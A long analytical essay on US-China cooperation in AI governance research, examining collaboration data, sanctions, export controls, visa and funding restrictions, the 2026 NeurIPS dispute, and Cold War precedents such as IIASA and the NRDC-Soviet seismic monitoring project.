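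Zhang and colleagues divide the history of AI collaboration into four phases, with a peak in 2017–2021 and "strategic bifurcation" from 2022 to 2025. That peak is consistent with the findings of Gallo and colleagues, because the number of joint papers could be at its highest while falling further and further below the expected number. Zhang and colleagues' study is the only large one that includes 2025, but they treat that year as the end of a phase that began three years before Trump returned. Many papers published in 2025 also came from projects that started before then.

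The broader decline began well before 2025, whether dated from 2017, 2019 or 2022. Trump's return cannot have caused it, though it may have sped it up or slowed it down. Joint research in general was already under pressure while the two governments were still signing declarations together, so it does not fit Li's picture of research ties that withstood a sudden political freeze.

Bucknall and colleagues rank China first among American authors' foreign partners in AI safety research, but their ranking stops in 2022. It counts a paper with American, Chinese and British authors once for China and once for Britain. A country can also keep its rank while collaboration declines, as the United States has remained China's largest partner in critical technologies through years of decline. Chinese safety research has also been growing quickly. Concordia AI found an average of almost 15 Chinese papers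 a month on the safety of frontier models in the half-year before its May 2024 report, compared with six a month in the seven months before that. Joint papers would have had to rise to about two and a half times their earlier number to keep their share of this work.

### Who counts as a partner

Nearly all these figures depend on the institutions that authors list on their papers, which may not match where they live or whom they work with. If a researcher with posts at both an American and a Chinese university writes a paper alone, some databases would record it as international. The number of researchers with such dual affiliations fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021, according to an analysis for *Nature* cited in the Scientific American article. Some of the decline in joint papers may therefore come from researchers who gave up a second post or stopped listing it, rather than from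 colleagues who stopped working together.

Company papers are also hard to classify by country. Concordia AI left ByteDance off its map of Chinese safety research groups because the company's researchers had done the relevant work in the United States. A paper by that team and an American university could count as joint by the employer's nationality but as purely American by location. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing presents the reverse problem, since the company is American but the laboratory is in China.

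The fall in dual affiliations is still a loss, because people who belong to two institutions often introduce their colleagues to each other. So fewer ordinary researchers continued to link the two countries, a decline that began years before 2025.

The best-known participants in unofficial work on AI governance stayed involved. Yao and Bengio, who helped write the first IDAIS statement in 2023, both attended the Shanghai session in July 2025. A year later Bengio and Xue Lan spoke at a safety forum in Shanghai with Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

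American government scientists may have become less involved. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists NIST among the organisations that wrote or reviewed two international standards on AI security in April 2024, along with Baidu, Tencent, Ant Group, OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither edition of the *Singapore Consensus* lists a contributor from NIST. Two projects are too few to establish a trend, but the absence is consistent with the American withdrawal from other international work on AI safety.

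### Governance research

Li's claim is about governance research, which none of these studies counts separately. NeurIPS papers are mostly about how to build and analyse AI systems. Web of Science mainly indexes journals and conference papers, whereas Brookings and Tsinghua published their glossaries on their own websites. A study that relied on such a database would miss much of the work Li describes, so a fall in joint papers does not refute his claim.

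The joint texts are better evidence for his claim. Before January 2025, the main ones were three IDAIS statements, the first pair of glossaries and a report by Concordia AI and Carnegie. Since then, researchers have produced two more IDAIS statements, two further instalments of the Chinese glossary with matching American entries, both editions of the *Singapore Consensus*, four essays on non-state actors and another report by Concordia AI and Carnegie, this time with Oxford. That is a clear increase, although the Oxford report, published in March 2025, must have been largely finished before the inauguration. But the numbers are so small that one or two projects make a large difference, and the *Singapore Consensus* depended heavily on Singapore's government and on scientists from other countries.

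The texts have also become somewhat more substantive. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries moved from official definitions to the unsettled term "loss of control", and Chan's proposals are more specific than the first IDAIS statement. But the institutions involved have still not run a joint experiment, so the kind of research they do together has not changed.

"Intensified" therefore fairly describes the joint writing of a small group of governance specialists, but not their meetings as a whole or joint AI research. Li puts the delegations to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue at almost 40 experts, and many of the same names appear in the other projects. The output of a group this small can double in a year if a few people decide to write more, and can mostly disappear if one foundation ends its funding or one ministry tells its scholars to stay at home.

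## How governments can cut research ties

The deregulation of 2025 changed American AI developers' obligations to their government, but it did not forbid American scientists to work with Chinese ones. It also removed a possible obstacle to such work. In January 2025 Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May the same department, now under Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule.

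A government that wants to end research ties has to use laws on other subjects, such as sanctions, exports, public money, immigration or secrecy. Universities and conference organisers often apply these laws more broadly than they need to, because they lose little by excluding a Chinese participant but can be fined heavily for dealing with a sanctioned organisation.

### Sanctions and the NeurIPS dispute

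The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). Americans must freeze the property of anyone on it and may not provide them with goods or services. The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in California, so the ban still applies to it in 2026, when the main conference is in Sydney. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reports that the conference had previously turned away only organisations on the SDN list, which Washington often uses against militants and drug traffickers.

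On 23 March 2026 the foundation published its handbook for authors, which ruled out "services", including peer review and publication, for people who represented sanctioned organisations. The handbook linked to OFAC's sanctions search tool to show which organisations these were, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the conference had never before explicitly tied submissions to American sanctions.

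The tool searches the SDN list and several other lists with much weaker legal effects. One of these lists covers Chinese companies that the US government associates with the military or with surveillance, including Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii. It bars Americans from trading in these companies' securities, but not from reviewing a Huawei engineer's paper. An author who searched the tool for "Huawei" would still have found a match and concluded that the conference had banned the company.

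Some coverage confused the lists. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) describes the new rule as a ban on organisations on the SDN list, which was the old rule. The tool leaves out the Commerce Department's Entity List, so the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would not have appeared in it because of its place on that list.

The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional society for computing, responded on 25 March. In demands printed by Guangming Daily, it asked all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and to submit no papers. It also threatened to remove the conference from its directory of recommended conferences and journals. The threat was serious because Chinese universities use the directory in promotions and appraisals, as *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, explains.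 The Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott call, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

On 26 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the official federation of China's scientific societies, accused the organisers of NeurIPS 2026 of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. The next day it stopped taking applications for money to attend the conference and redirected them to other conferences. It also refused to count papers from NeurIPS 2026 as achievements in applications for its own projects. But CAST said it would still recognise whatever academic standing China's scientific societies gave the papers after their own review.

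Some researchers outside China also refused to take part. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review for the conference.

NeurIPS withdrew the ban on 27 March, hours after CAST cut off the funding. The organisers apologised, blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, and replaced the link with one to the SDN list. They wrote on the NeurIPS home page, *2026 Conference*, that they had never meant to restrict anyone more than they were legally obliged to. The ban lasted four days and excluded nobody, because papers were not due until May.

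The legal basis for a ban remains. The handbook still states that the foundation is under American jurisdiction and must comply with sanctions. If OFAC put a Chinese university on the SDN list, the conference might have to turn away that university's researchers, wherever it met. The Transmitter mentions a partial precedent against a ban, OFAC's 2004 reversal of a ruling that would have made journals ask for permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. That decision concerned authors in those countries, so it does not settle what a conference may do for a university that is itself on the SDN list.

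#### What the dispute changed

CAST did not withdraw its measures after the apology. In April The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, interviewed researchers who were unsure whether to submit papers to NeurIPS. One former area chair, a scientist who supervises reviewers, knew many colleagues who had decided not to, because a NeurIPS paper might look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. The scientist also said that CAST and other national bodies had begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make the conferences more competitive.

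Chinese researchers do not appear to have abandoned the December conference. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 papers in the main track, about 49% more than the 5,290 accepted in 2025. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese institutions contributed more papers in 2025 than those of any other country or region. If, for example, they wrote a third of the 2025 papers and had all stayed away in 2026, everyone else would have had to more than double their output to reach the 2026 total.

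That growth could easily hide a smaller boycott, and Sokolov and Kogan do not sort the papers by country. At ICML, another leading conference, researchers at Chinese institutions were first authors of 2,446 of the 6,341 papers in July 2026, compared with 1,675 for the United States, according to 网易's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026). These figures cannot show whether there was a boycott, because researchers had almost certainly submitted the papers before the dispute began.

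Some prominent Chinese researchers stayed involved in NeurIPS 2026, though some younger researchers may have stayed away to protect their careers. The organising committee listed on the home page of NeurIPS (2026) includes Yisen Wang of Peking University and an employee of the Chinese company Ant Group. The programme lists Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, as an invited speaker for 8 December. He is the first person to give an invited talk at the main venue while working for a university or research institute in mainland China, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026).

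The CCF may also have less influence over authors than its threat suggested. It had downgraded another large conference, IJCAI, from its A category to B, yet Chinese researchers submitted more than 4,000 papers to IJCAI in 2026, over 60% of all submissions. 雷峰网 concludes that people overestimate the effect of the ratings. That conclusion holds only if the authors knew about the downgrade when they submitted, and the article does not say when it happened. Removal from the directory would also be a harsher penalty than a lower grade.

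### Export controls and published research

American export controls cover technology and software as well as goods such as AI chips. They also apply inside the United States. If a laboratory in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen who works there, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to China, and the laboratory may need a licence.

Most university research is exempt from these rules as "fundamental research". This means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. The Export Administration Regulations do not cover technology and software that arise from such research and that the researchers intend to publish. The principle goes back to a directive President Reagan signed in 1985 that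 made classification the normal way for the government to keep federally funded basic research secret.

The exemption ends in several places that matter for joint work on AI:

- It covers the results of research but not everything that goes into it. A company's confidential code remains controlled when the company lends it to a university, and so does a restricted chip.
- Researchers lose the exemption if a sponsor can veto publication, although a sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information or delay it briefly for a patent.
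- Results that the researchers decide to keep secret are no longer exempt, even if nobody asked them to.

The last limit is awkward for AI safety because it encourages researchers to publish even in the experiments where they have the most reason to withhold results. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory retrain an open-weight model to see how dangerous it can become. Publishing everything would help attackers, but if they withhold the most dangerous results, the regulations apply to those results again, and the Americans may need a licence to share them with their Chinese partners.

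Export rules are stricter for partners on the US Entity List. Much ordinary software can go to most Chinese universities without a licence, but anything subject to the export regulations usually needs one if it goes to a listed organisation. For example, an American can send a published paper to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the list, and discuss it with the staff, but sending them an unpublished evaluation tool without a licence could be an offence.

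The protection for university research did not cover the work of John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, because his project had restrictions that ordinary university research does not have. He worked on plasma devices for drones for the US Air Force and gave graduate students from China and Iran access to controlled data. A jury convicted him in 2008 under the separate, stricter law on arms exports, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

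Organisers have also interpreted these controls too broadly. In May 2019, after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, the IEEE, a New York-based engineering society, barred the company's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. The CCF suspended its cooperation with one of the IEEE's member societies in protest. The IEEE lifted the ban within two weeks, after the department clarified that the listing did not prevent peer review. The 2026 NeurIPS dispute involved a different list but followed almost the same course.

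### Conditions on public money

A government can also attach conditions to its grants. It can do this without finding that the research is dangerous, and researchers who refuse the conditions can continue their work with other funding.

The most complete ban of this kind is the Wolf Amendment, named after Congressman Frank Wolf. Congress first passed it in 2011 and has repeated it in later annual spending acts. It bars NASA from using its funds to work "bilaterally in any way" with China or any Chinese-owned company, or to host official Chinese visitors at its sites. NASA can make an exception if it certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and includes no official directly involved in human rights abuses.

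The ban also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, so it can obstruct official talks on science policy as well as space research. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the White House office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on meetings with a Chinese delegation. The Justice Department disagreed because it thought Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way.

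In 2013 the organisers of an exoplanet conference at a NASA centre in California turned away Chinese scientists. NASA reversed the decision after Wolf objected that his clause covered only bilateral activities, not multinational conferences. Bilateral work is also possible. In 2023 NASA made the certification its researchers needed to apply for rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back from the Moon, and in 2025 two American universities were among the borrowers China chose. But the procedure takes so long and draws so much political attention that NASA has rarely used it.

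Congress could easily write a Wolf Amendment for AI that bars the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American computing research, from funding any project with a Chinese partner. Congress has not gone that far, but two measures come close.

The defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year restricts Pentagon funding for fundamental research that American universities do with Chinese academic institutions on a Pentagon list, though officials can waive the restriction. Export controls exempt fundamental research, so a researcher can comply with them and still lose a Pentagon grant.

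The SAFE Research Act would go much further. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, proposed to deny federal science grants to researchers who had worked with people at "hostile" foreign institutions within the previous five years, including on joint papers. In September 2025 his committee reported that about 1,400 papers from the preceding two years acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese partners. The House added the proposal to its version of the 2026 defence act that month, but negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the final text in December. Congress writes a new defence act every year, so supporters of the proposal can try to add it again.

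The five-year rule would have made the proposal unusually powerful. Grant conditions ordinarily affect the project that the grant pays for, but this rule would have penalised scientists for earlier work that was legal at the time and that the government had not funded. A professor with a federal robotics grant might have hesitated to co-author a paper on AI safety with a colleague at Tsinghua.

American prosecutors have also used grant forms against researchers. Under the China Initiative, the Justice Department charged several academics with concealing Chinese posts or income when they applied for federal money. In January 2022 it dropped its case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after charging him. The initiative ended soon afterwards, but Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that people still worry about whether even to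 give a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at an American public university was careful about contact with Chinese colleagues, although he publishes all his work, because "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side."

### The science and technology agreement

The United States and China signed a science and technology cooperation agreement in January 1979, weeks after they established diplomatic relations. It is the framework for cooperation between their government agencies and laboratories. One project under the agreement followed almost 250,000 Chinese women and found that folic acid prevents serious birth defects.

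The two governments usually renewed the agreement every five years. In August 2023 the Biden administration extended it by only six months, then by six more, while the two sides negotiated its terms. It lapsed in August 2024. On 13 December 2024 the two governments signed a protocol that extended it for five years from the date of the lapse, to August 2029.

The renewed agreement is narrower and covers only basic research between the governments. The American side excluded critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. An American agency therefore cannot use the agreement as a framework for joint work on AI models, though it could still study earthquakes or influenza with a Chinese counterpart. The agreement also added rules on researchers' safety, data exchange, settling disputes and ending projects if one side breaks its commitments.

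Universities and foundations have never needed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement to work with Chinese partners. Scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety still met in Venice in 2024, when the agreement had lapsed for more than three months. It helps universities and foundations mainly by showing cautious university administrators that both governments still approve of scientific contact.

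### Visas

American law lets the president suspend the entry of any group of foreigners whose arrival would harm the national interest. In May 2020 Trump used this power against Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy, under which civilian technology serves the armed forces. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September, and Biden left the order in force. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but within weeks Trump said that Chinese students were welcome.

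A visa ban affects long visits most, because a doctoral student cannot run experiments in an American laboratory from Beijing. The loss can continue after the rules change. The computer scientist who spoke to The Wire China said his university now gets hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

Moving a meeting to another country does not always solve visa problems. IJCAI met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. China had the most registered participants, with 669 (26% of the total), two more than Germany. Its researchers had 541 papers accepted. But a reporter from 雷峰网 saw far fewer Chinese researchers at the venue than expected from these numbers. An Bo, a senior member of the programme committee, largely blamed strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who had refused many applicants.

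The article does not give the number of refusals, and some people may have stayed at home for other reasons. The United States had no part in these decisions. The organisers are considering programme changes for next year's conference in Kyoto that would help more Chinese researchers take part.

Coauthors can finish a paper by email, but people trying to build trust lose more when they cannot meet. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue avoids some of this problem by meeting in third countries. A few dozen well-known experts can also get visas more easily than hundreds of students.

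### Chinese controls on travel, organisations and data

Staff of China's public institutions, who include most of its researchers, generally need their employer's permission to travel abroad for work. China's exit and entry law also lets the authorities stop any citizen from leaving if they think the trip might endanger national security.

In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that the travellers might give away secrets or that the Americans might detain them as a bargaining chip. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and their meetings afterwards. ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute*, an automated news digest, relays a report that Beijing also restricted the founders of the AI start-up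 Manus from leaving the country while Meta was trying to buy the company. Neither case involved AI governance research, but officials could use the same powers against a scholar travelling to a dialogue in Munich.

#### The law on foreign organisations

Since January 2017, a Chinese law has put foreign non-profits that work in mainland China under police supervision. They must either register an office, which requires an approved Chinese body to sponsor them, or have a Chinese partner file each temporary activity. Chinese people and institutions may not accept money from a foreign non-profit that has done neither. The law covers foundations and think tanks, which pay for and run most unofficial dialogues on AI.

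China's law on foreign NGOs largely exempts exchanges between Chinese universities or scientific institutes and foreign ones, which other rules cover. An American university can therefore run a joint laboratory with a Chinese one without falling under the law, while an American foundation that wants to fund a two-day workshop in Beijing may have to comply with it.

Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat, worked for the International Crisis Group, a non-profit that studies conflicts. Chinese authorities detained him in December 2018, days after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at the request of the United States. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson pointed out that his organisation had not registered in China, so its staff might have broken the law by working there. The authorities later charged him with spying and held him until September 2021. Most observers regarded his detention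 as retaliation for the Huawei arrest, and the registration law gave the authorities a ready justification.

#### Data and secrets

Chinese organisations must pass a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and the authorities can define that category broadly. In 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic writing, cut off foreign universities' access to dissertations, conference papers and other collections, citing the rules on data exports. Foreign scholars of Chinese AI policy lost some of their sources, though they had broken no rules.

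In March 2024 China's Cyberspace Administration exempted data produced in academic cooperation from its data export requirements, as long as they include no personal information or "important data". The exemption resembles the American one for fundamental research, but gives scientists less certainty. An American scientist can usually keep the exemption by publishing, but a Chinese scientist has to judge whether officials might consider a dataset important.

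China's laws on espionage and state secrets have also become broader. Since July 2023 the definition of espionage has included obtaining documents or data that bear on national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets. Since May 2024 public bodies have had to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. A Chinese scholar can discuss published regulations with an American without much danger. The American would find it more useful to hear how a ministry actually decides which models to approve, but explaining that is riskier.

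### Which controls reach dialogues and which reach laboratories

American controls mostly restrict money, equipment and unpublished technology, so they affect laboratories far more than dialogues. Chinese controls apply to people and organisations, and they can stop a dialogue even if no American agency funds it. The ranking below is a judgement based on the law and cases above, with 1 for the control with the greatest reach as of December 2026.

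| Control | Privately funded dialogue | Laboratory work | Main reason for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese limits on travel | 1 | 5 | An employer can keep a whole delegation at home, but co-authors can still work remotely |
| China's law on foreign organisations | 2 | 8 | It covers foundations and think tanks, and largely leaves out universities |
| Visas | 3 | 3 | Dialogues can move to another country, while students need to stay for years |
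| Chinese data and secrecy rules | 4 | 4 | They make speakers cautious, and they can block the datasets an experiment needs |
| US sanctions (SDN list) | 5 | 6 | They stop almost all dealings, but only with organisations on the list |
| US funding conditions | 6 | 1 | Foundations can ignore them, but many laboratories depend on federal grants |
| US export controls | 7 | 2 | Conversation about published work is exempt, but equipment and withheld results are not |
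| The science and technology agreement | 8 | 7 | It concerns government agencies, and no longer covers AI |

Two decisions in Washington could quickly change this ranking. A law like the SAFE Research Act would rank funding conditions higher in the dialogue column, because many American participants hold university posts and some receive federal grants. The Treasury could do more damage by adding Tsinghua University to the SDN list. Brookings would then probably have to stop the dialogue or apply for a licence, even though private foundations fund the dialogue.

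## Why research ties can outlast official ones, tested on past cases

The two governments went 28 months without official talks on AI risk, and the main unofficial dialogues kept meeting during that time. Yaqi Li, in China Focus, explains why research on AI governance survived a political freeze that, in his view, cooperation on climate and arms control could not. His explanation rests on four premises:

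- Private foundations pay for the work and universities or non-profits host it, so a government cannot end it just by losing interest.
- Both countries face the same risks, and one can learn about them without leaving the other with less knowledge.
- No official body assesses the risks of AI, so researchers do work that nobody else is doing.
- The people involved know one another and will find another route if a government closes one channel.

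Li tests these premises almost entirely on AI dialogues that were still running when he wrote. Older attempts at cooperation between rivals are a better test because some failed and the others lasted long enough to judge.

### Private money and independent hosts

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, brought scientists from communist and capitalist countries together to study problems such as energy, food supply and pollution. President Lyndon Johnson's staff suggested an East–West institute in 1966, and scientific organisations from 12 countries founded IIASA in 1972. Governments provided most of the money, but the members were bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) gives an insider's account of what happened when the American government left.

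The Reagan administration dropped IIASA from its budget in 1981. Congress restored the money for 1982, and the administration removed it again for 1983. By then a British magazine had accused Arkady Belozerov, a Soviet official at the institute, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned and went home. On 20 March 1982 Reagan wrote to the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, that American support would end that year. He said that money was short and that the Soviets and Eastern Europeans took Western techniques and data without giving anything comparable in return. He also mentioned the spying case and the repression in Poland. The letter is in *International Institute for Applied System Analysis* (1986), a file of declassified papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library.

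Because the National Academy held the membership in IIASA, the White House could stop paying but could not resign on the Academy's behalf. Reagan's science adviser suggested that the Academy give notice, and it did so with effect from the end of 1982. IIASA's American supporters had set up a planning group in December 1981 to prepare for this. Its chairman, Charles Maechling of the Carnegie Endowment, had been the Academy's lawyer during the negotiations that created the institute. After failing to reverse the decision, the group looked for another American organisation to take over the membership, and both the Academy and the administration promised not to stand in its way.

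Howard Raiffa, a Harvard professor who had been IIASA's first director, approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a separate learned society in Massachusetts. Its council voted to take over the American membership from 1 January 1983, so it continued without a gap. The society raised $1.15 million for that year, 57% of the American dues. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, as it had the year before.

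The rescue could easily have failed. In 1982 senior officials in Moscow decided to leave the institute, partly because they did not want to pay when Washington would not. Jermen Gvishiani, who had negotiated its creation for the Soviet side, gathered Communist Party secretaries to lobby his superior, Guri Marchuk. Marchuk then won over Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB and soon the Soviet leader. A similar rescue failed in Britain, where the Royal Society withdrew and the engineering society that agreed to replace it could not find the money.

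The Americans remained members, but by 1987 they were paying about half of what they owed. Most Eastern European members had cut their hard-currency payments in proportion, and IIASA's council had lowered its scale of dues to match. Congress set aside $500,000 for the institute's projects in the 1986 budget, but the White House blocked the grant in March 1987. Meadows (1987), an American scientist who had worked with colleagues at IIASA, wrote a few days later that the White House had given no security reason this time.

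In 1989 the American Academy told the State Department that it would leave the institute at the end of the year unless the government resumed paying full dues. That December, weeks after the fall of the Berlin Wall, President George H. W. Bush decided that the United States should take part. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates the return of full government funding to 1992. The original member, by then part of the National Academies, rejoined in 2003.

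Private money therefore kept the American place open for almost a decade, much longer than the recent gap in official talks on AI, though it did not pay for everything. An institute with a permanent research staff costs far more than a dialogue that meets two or three times a year, so the AI dialogues should be easier to sustain on foundation grants.

#### Pressure on funders, and hosts that belong to the state

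A hostile government can cut its own funding and also put pressure on private donors. It can challenge the tax exemptions that American foundations depend on, and Congress can summon foundation officers to explain a grant. IIASA's donors did not face this pressure because the Reagan administration had promised neutrality. The case therefore shows less than Li claims. It shows that private money can replace public money when the government tolerates it.

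The other objection is that Chinese hosts are rarely independent of the state. IIASA's history suggests that this matters less than it seems. The Soviet member was no more independent than Tsinghua is, and Gvishiani was deputy head of a state committee and the son-in-law of a former premier. Only the Americans needed independence, because their government had withdrawn. Gvishiani managed to keep his government's permission, which was all the Soviet side needed.

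The same was true of AI in 2025, when Washington lost interest in international AI governance and Beijing did not. The Chinese government wanted the dialogue to continue, so Tsinghua did not need to be independent of it. A partial test of the opposite situation came in August 2022, when Beijing suspended official talks on climate and some military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Li counts that crisis among those the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue survived. Beijing was evidently willing to let scholars talk when it had told officials to stop, but it has never opposed the scholars' dialogue itself.

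### Shared risks and shared knowledge

In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor nuclear test sites in both countries. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan refused, and his administration argued that nobody could verify a ban.

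Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, proposed the project at a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986. Six days later the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement with Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy and an adviser to Gorbachev. Under the agreement, American and Soviet seismologists would run three stations around the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and three around the Nevada Test Site.

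The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had a month to begin. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, said it raised about $1 million in three weeks. In *Thomas C. Cochran Oral History* (2026), he remembered half a million dollars from each of three foundations, or $1.5 million in total. The lower figure is probably more reliable, because he gave it within a year of the events. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million.

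The American government both helped and obstructed the project. Before the workshop, the deputy secretary of state sent DeWind a short letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the trip. The seismologists got an export licence for their equipment in just over a week. But when Soviet seismologists wanted to visit the planned stations in Nevada, the administration required them first to watch an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring technique. The Soviet scientists refused, so the two teams chose the sites in California, using slides, rock samples and maps. The Soviet scientists first reached Nevada two years after the project began.

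On the Soviet side, the project was never independent of the government. When the Americans reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, they learned they did not have permission to go near the test site. Cochran and a member of the Soviet Academy wrote a memorandum agreeing that the research did not require recordings of nuclear tests, and the authorities then let the team travel. The team set up the first station on 9 July, the same day the leadership of the Soviet Communist Party (CPSU) formally approved the project. The CPSU Central Committee's resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet team and ordered coverage in *Pravda* and on television.

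#### What the seismologists could share

The stations were useful to both countries because of a dispute over a treaty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans estimated the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves that reached distant stations. They first measured the magnitude of the wave, M, and then worked out the yield in kilotons, q, from the formula

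M = A + B log q + bias correction

A and B are constants that seismologists derive from past explosions of known size. The Americans had derived theirs from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under Kazakhstan carries the waves better, so a Soviet bomb looked larger than an American one of the same size unless seismologists corrected for the difference. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the example of an American test in Alaska in 1965. Its yield was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300.

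American officials used too small a correction for Kazakhstan and, through most of the 1980s, accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The new Kazakh stations could help settle the matter by recording American tests, whose yields the US government knew, and measuring how much strength the waves lost on the way from Nevada. Waves lose the same amount in the other direction, so the Americans could use this measurement to correct their estimates of Soviet tests. Cochran pointed out that the Soviets could use the same method to improve their estimates of American tests.

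Stations inside the country also record types of wave that are hard to measure from far away, and combining several types makes an estimate more accurate. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z)

If a method has an uncertainty factor of 2, its estimate for a 150-kiloton test will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons 95% of the time. Combining two methods that are each this accurate reduces the factor to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5.

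This case supports Li's premise about as well as any could. Each country learned more about the other's tests, neither lost any knowledge, and both had an interest in avoiding false accusations. But the partners could share so much only because they had left out the most sensitive data, recordings of Soviet tests. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a military official flew to each station before every test, shut down the instruments and sealed them. Delays in restarting them kept the stations out of action about half the time that spring. The scientists could still record earthquakes, industrial blasts and American tests, which was enough for most of their purposes.

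#### From the private stations to the official experiment

In August and September 1988, the US and Soviet governments conducted the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* treats the experiment as the official continuation of the NRDC's project, and credits Cochran and three other American and Soviet physicists with proposing it.

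The evidence for that is weak. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the idea for the experiment came out of talks in Geneva in 1987, to which the governments had sent specialists from their nuclear weapons laboratories. The foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988. The experiment also used CORRTEX, a technique that the Reagan administration had been promoting since before the NRDC signed any agreement. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to a demonstration in April 1986. In CORRTEX, the bomb's shock wave crushes a cable in a nearby hole, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives an estimate of the yield.

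CORRTEX needs preparation at the site, so it cannot detect a secret test and could not police a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who said that some of his colleagues considered this an advantage because it would delay such a ban. Both men had an interest in the argument, since one worked for a consortium of seismologists and the other for the NRDC. But the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. The experiment also gave reason to doubt CORRTEX, the official technique. At the Nevada explosion on 17 August, CORRTEX reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismic stations gave 140.

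The governments settled their dispute over verification, and the US Senate approved the treaty in September 1990. The private project is better seen as a parallel effort that the administration disliked but tolerated. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) claim in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* that the project influenced Congress instead. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American tests as long as the Soviets did the same. The Senate did not agree to a moratorium until 1992.

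#### When knowledge also gives an advantage

The American nuclear weapons laboratories had less success with China. From the mid-1990s, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia held technical exchanges with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. They discussed how to guard and account for nuclear material, control exports and verify a test ban. In July 1998, at an institute in Beijing, American and Chinese specialists demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material.

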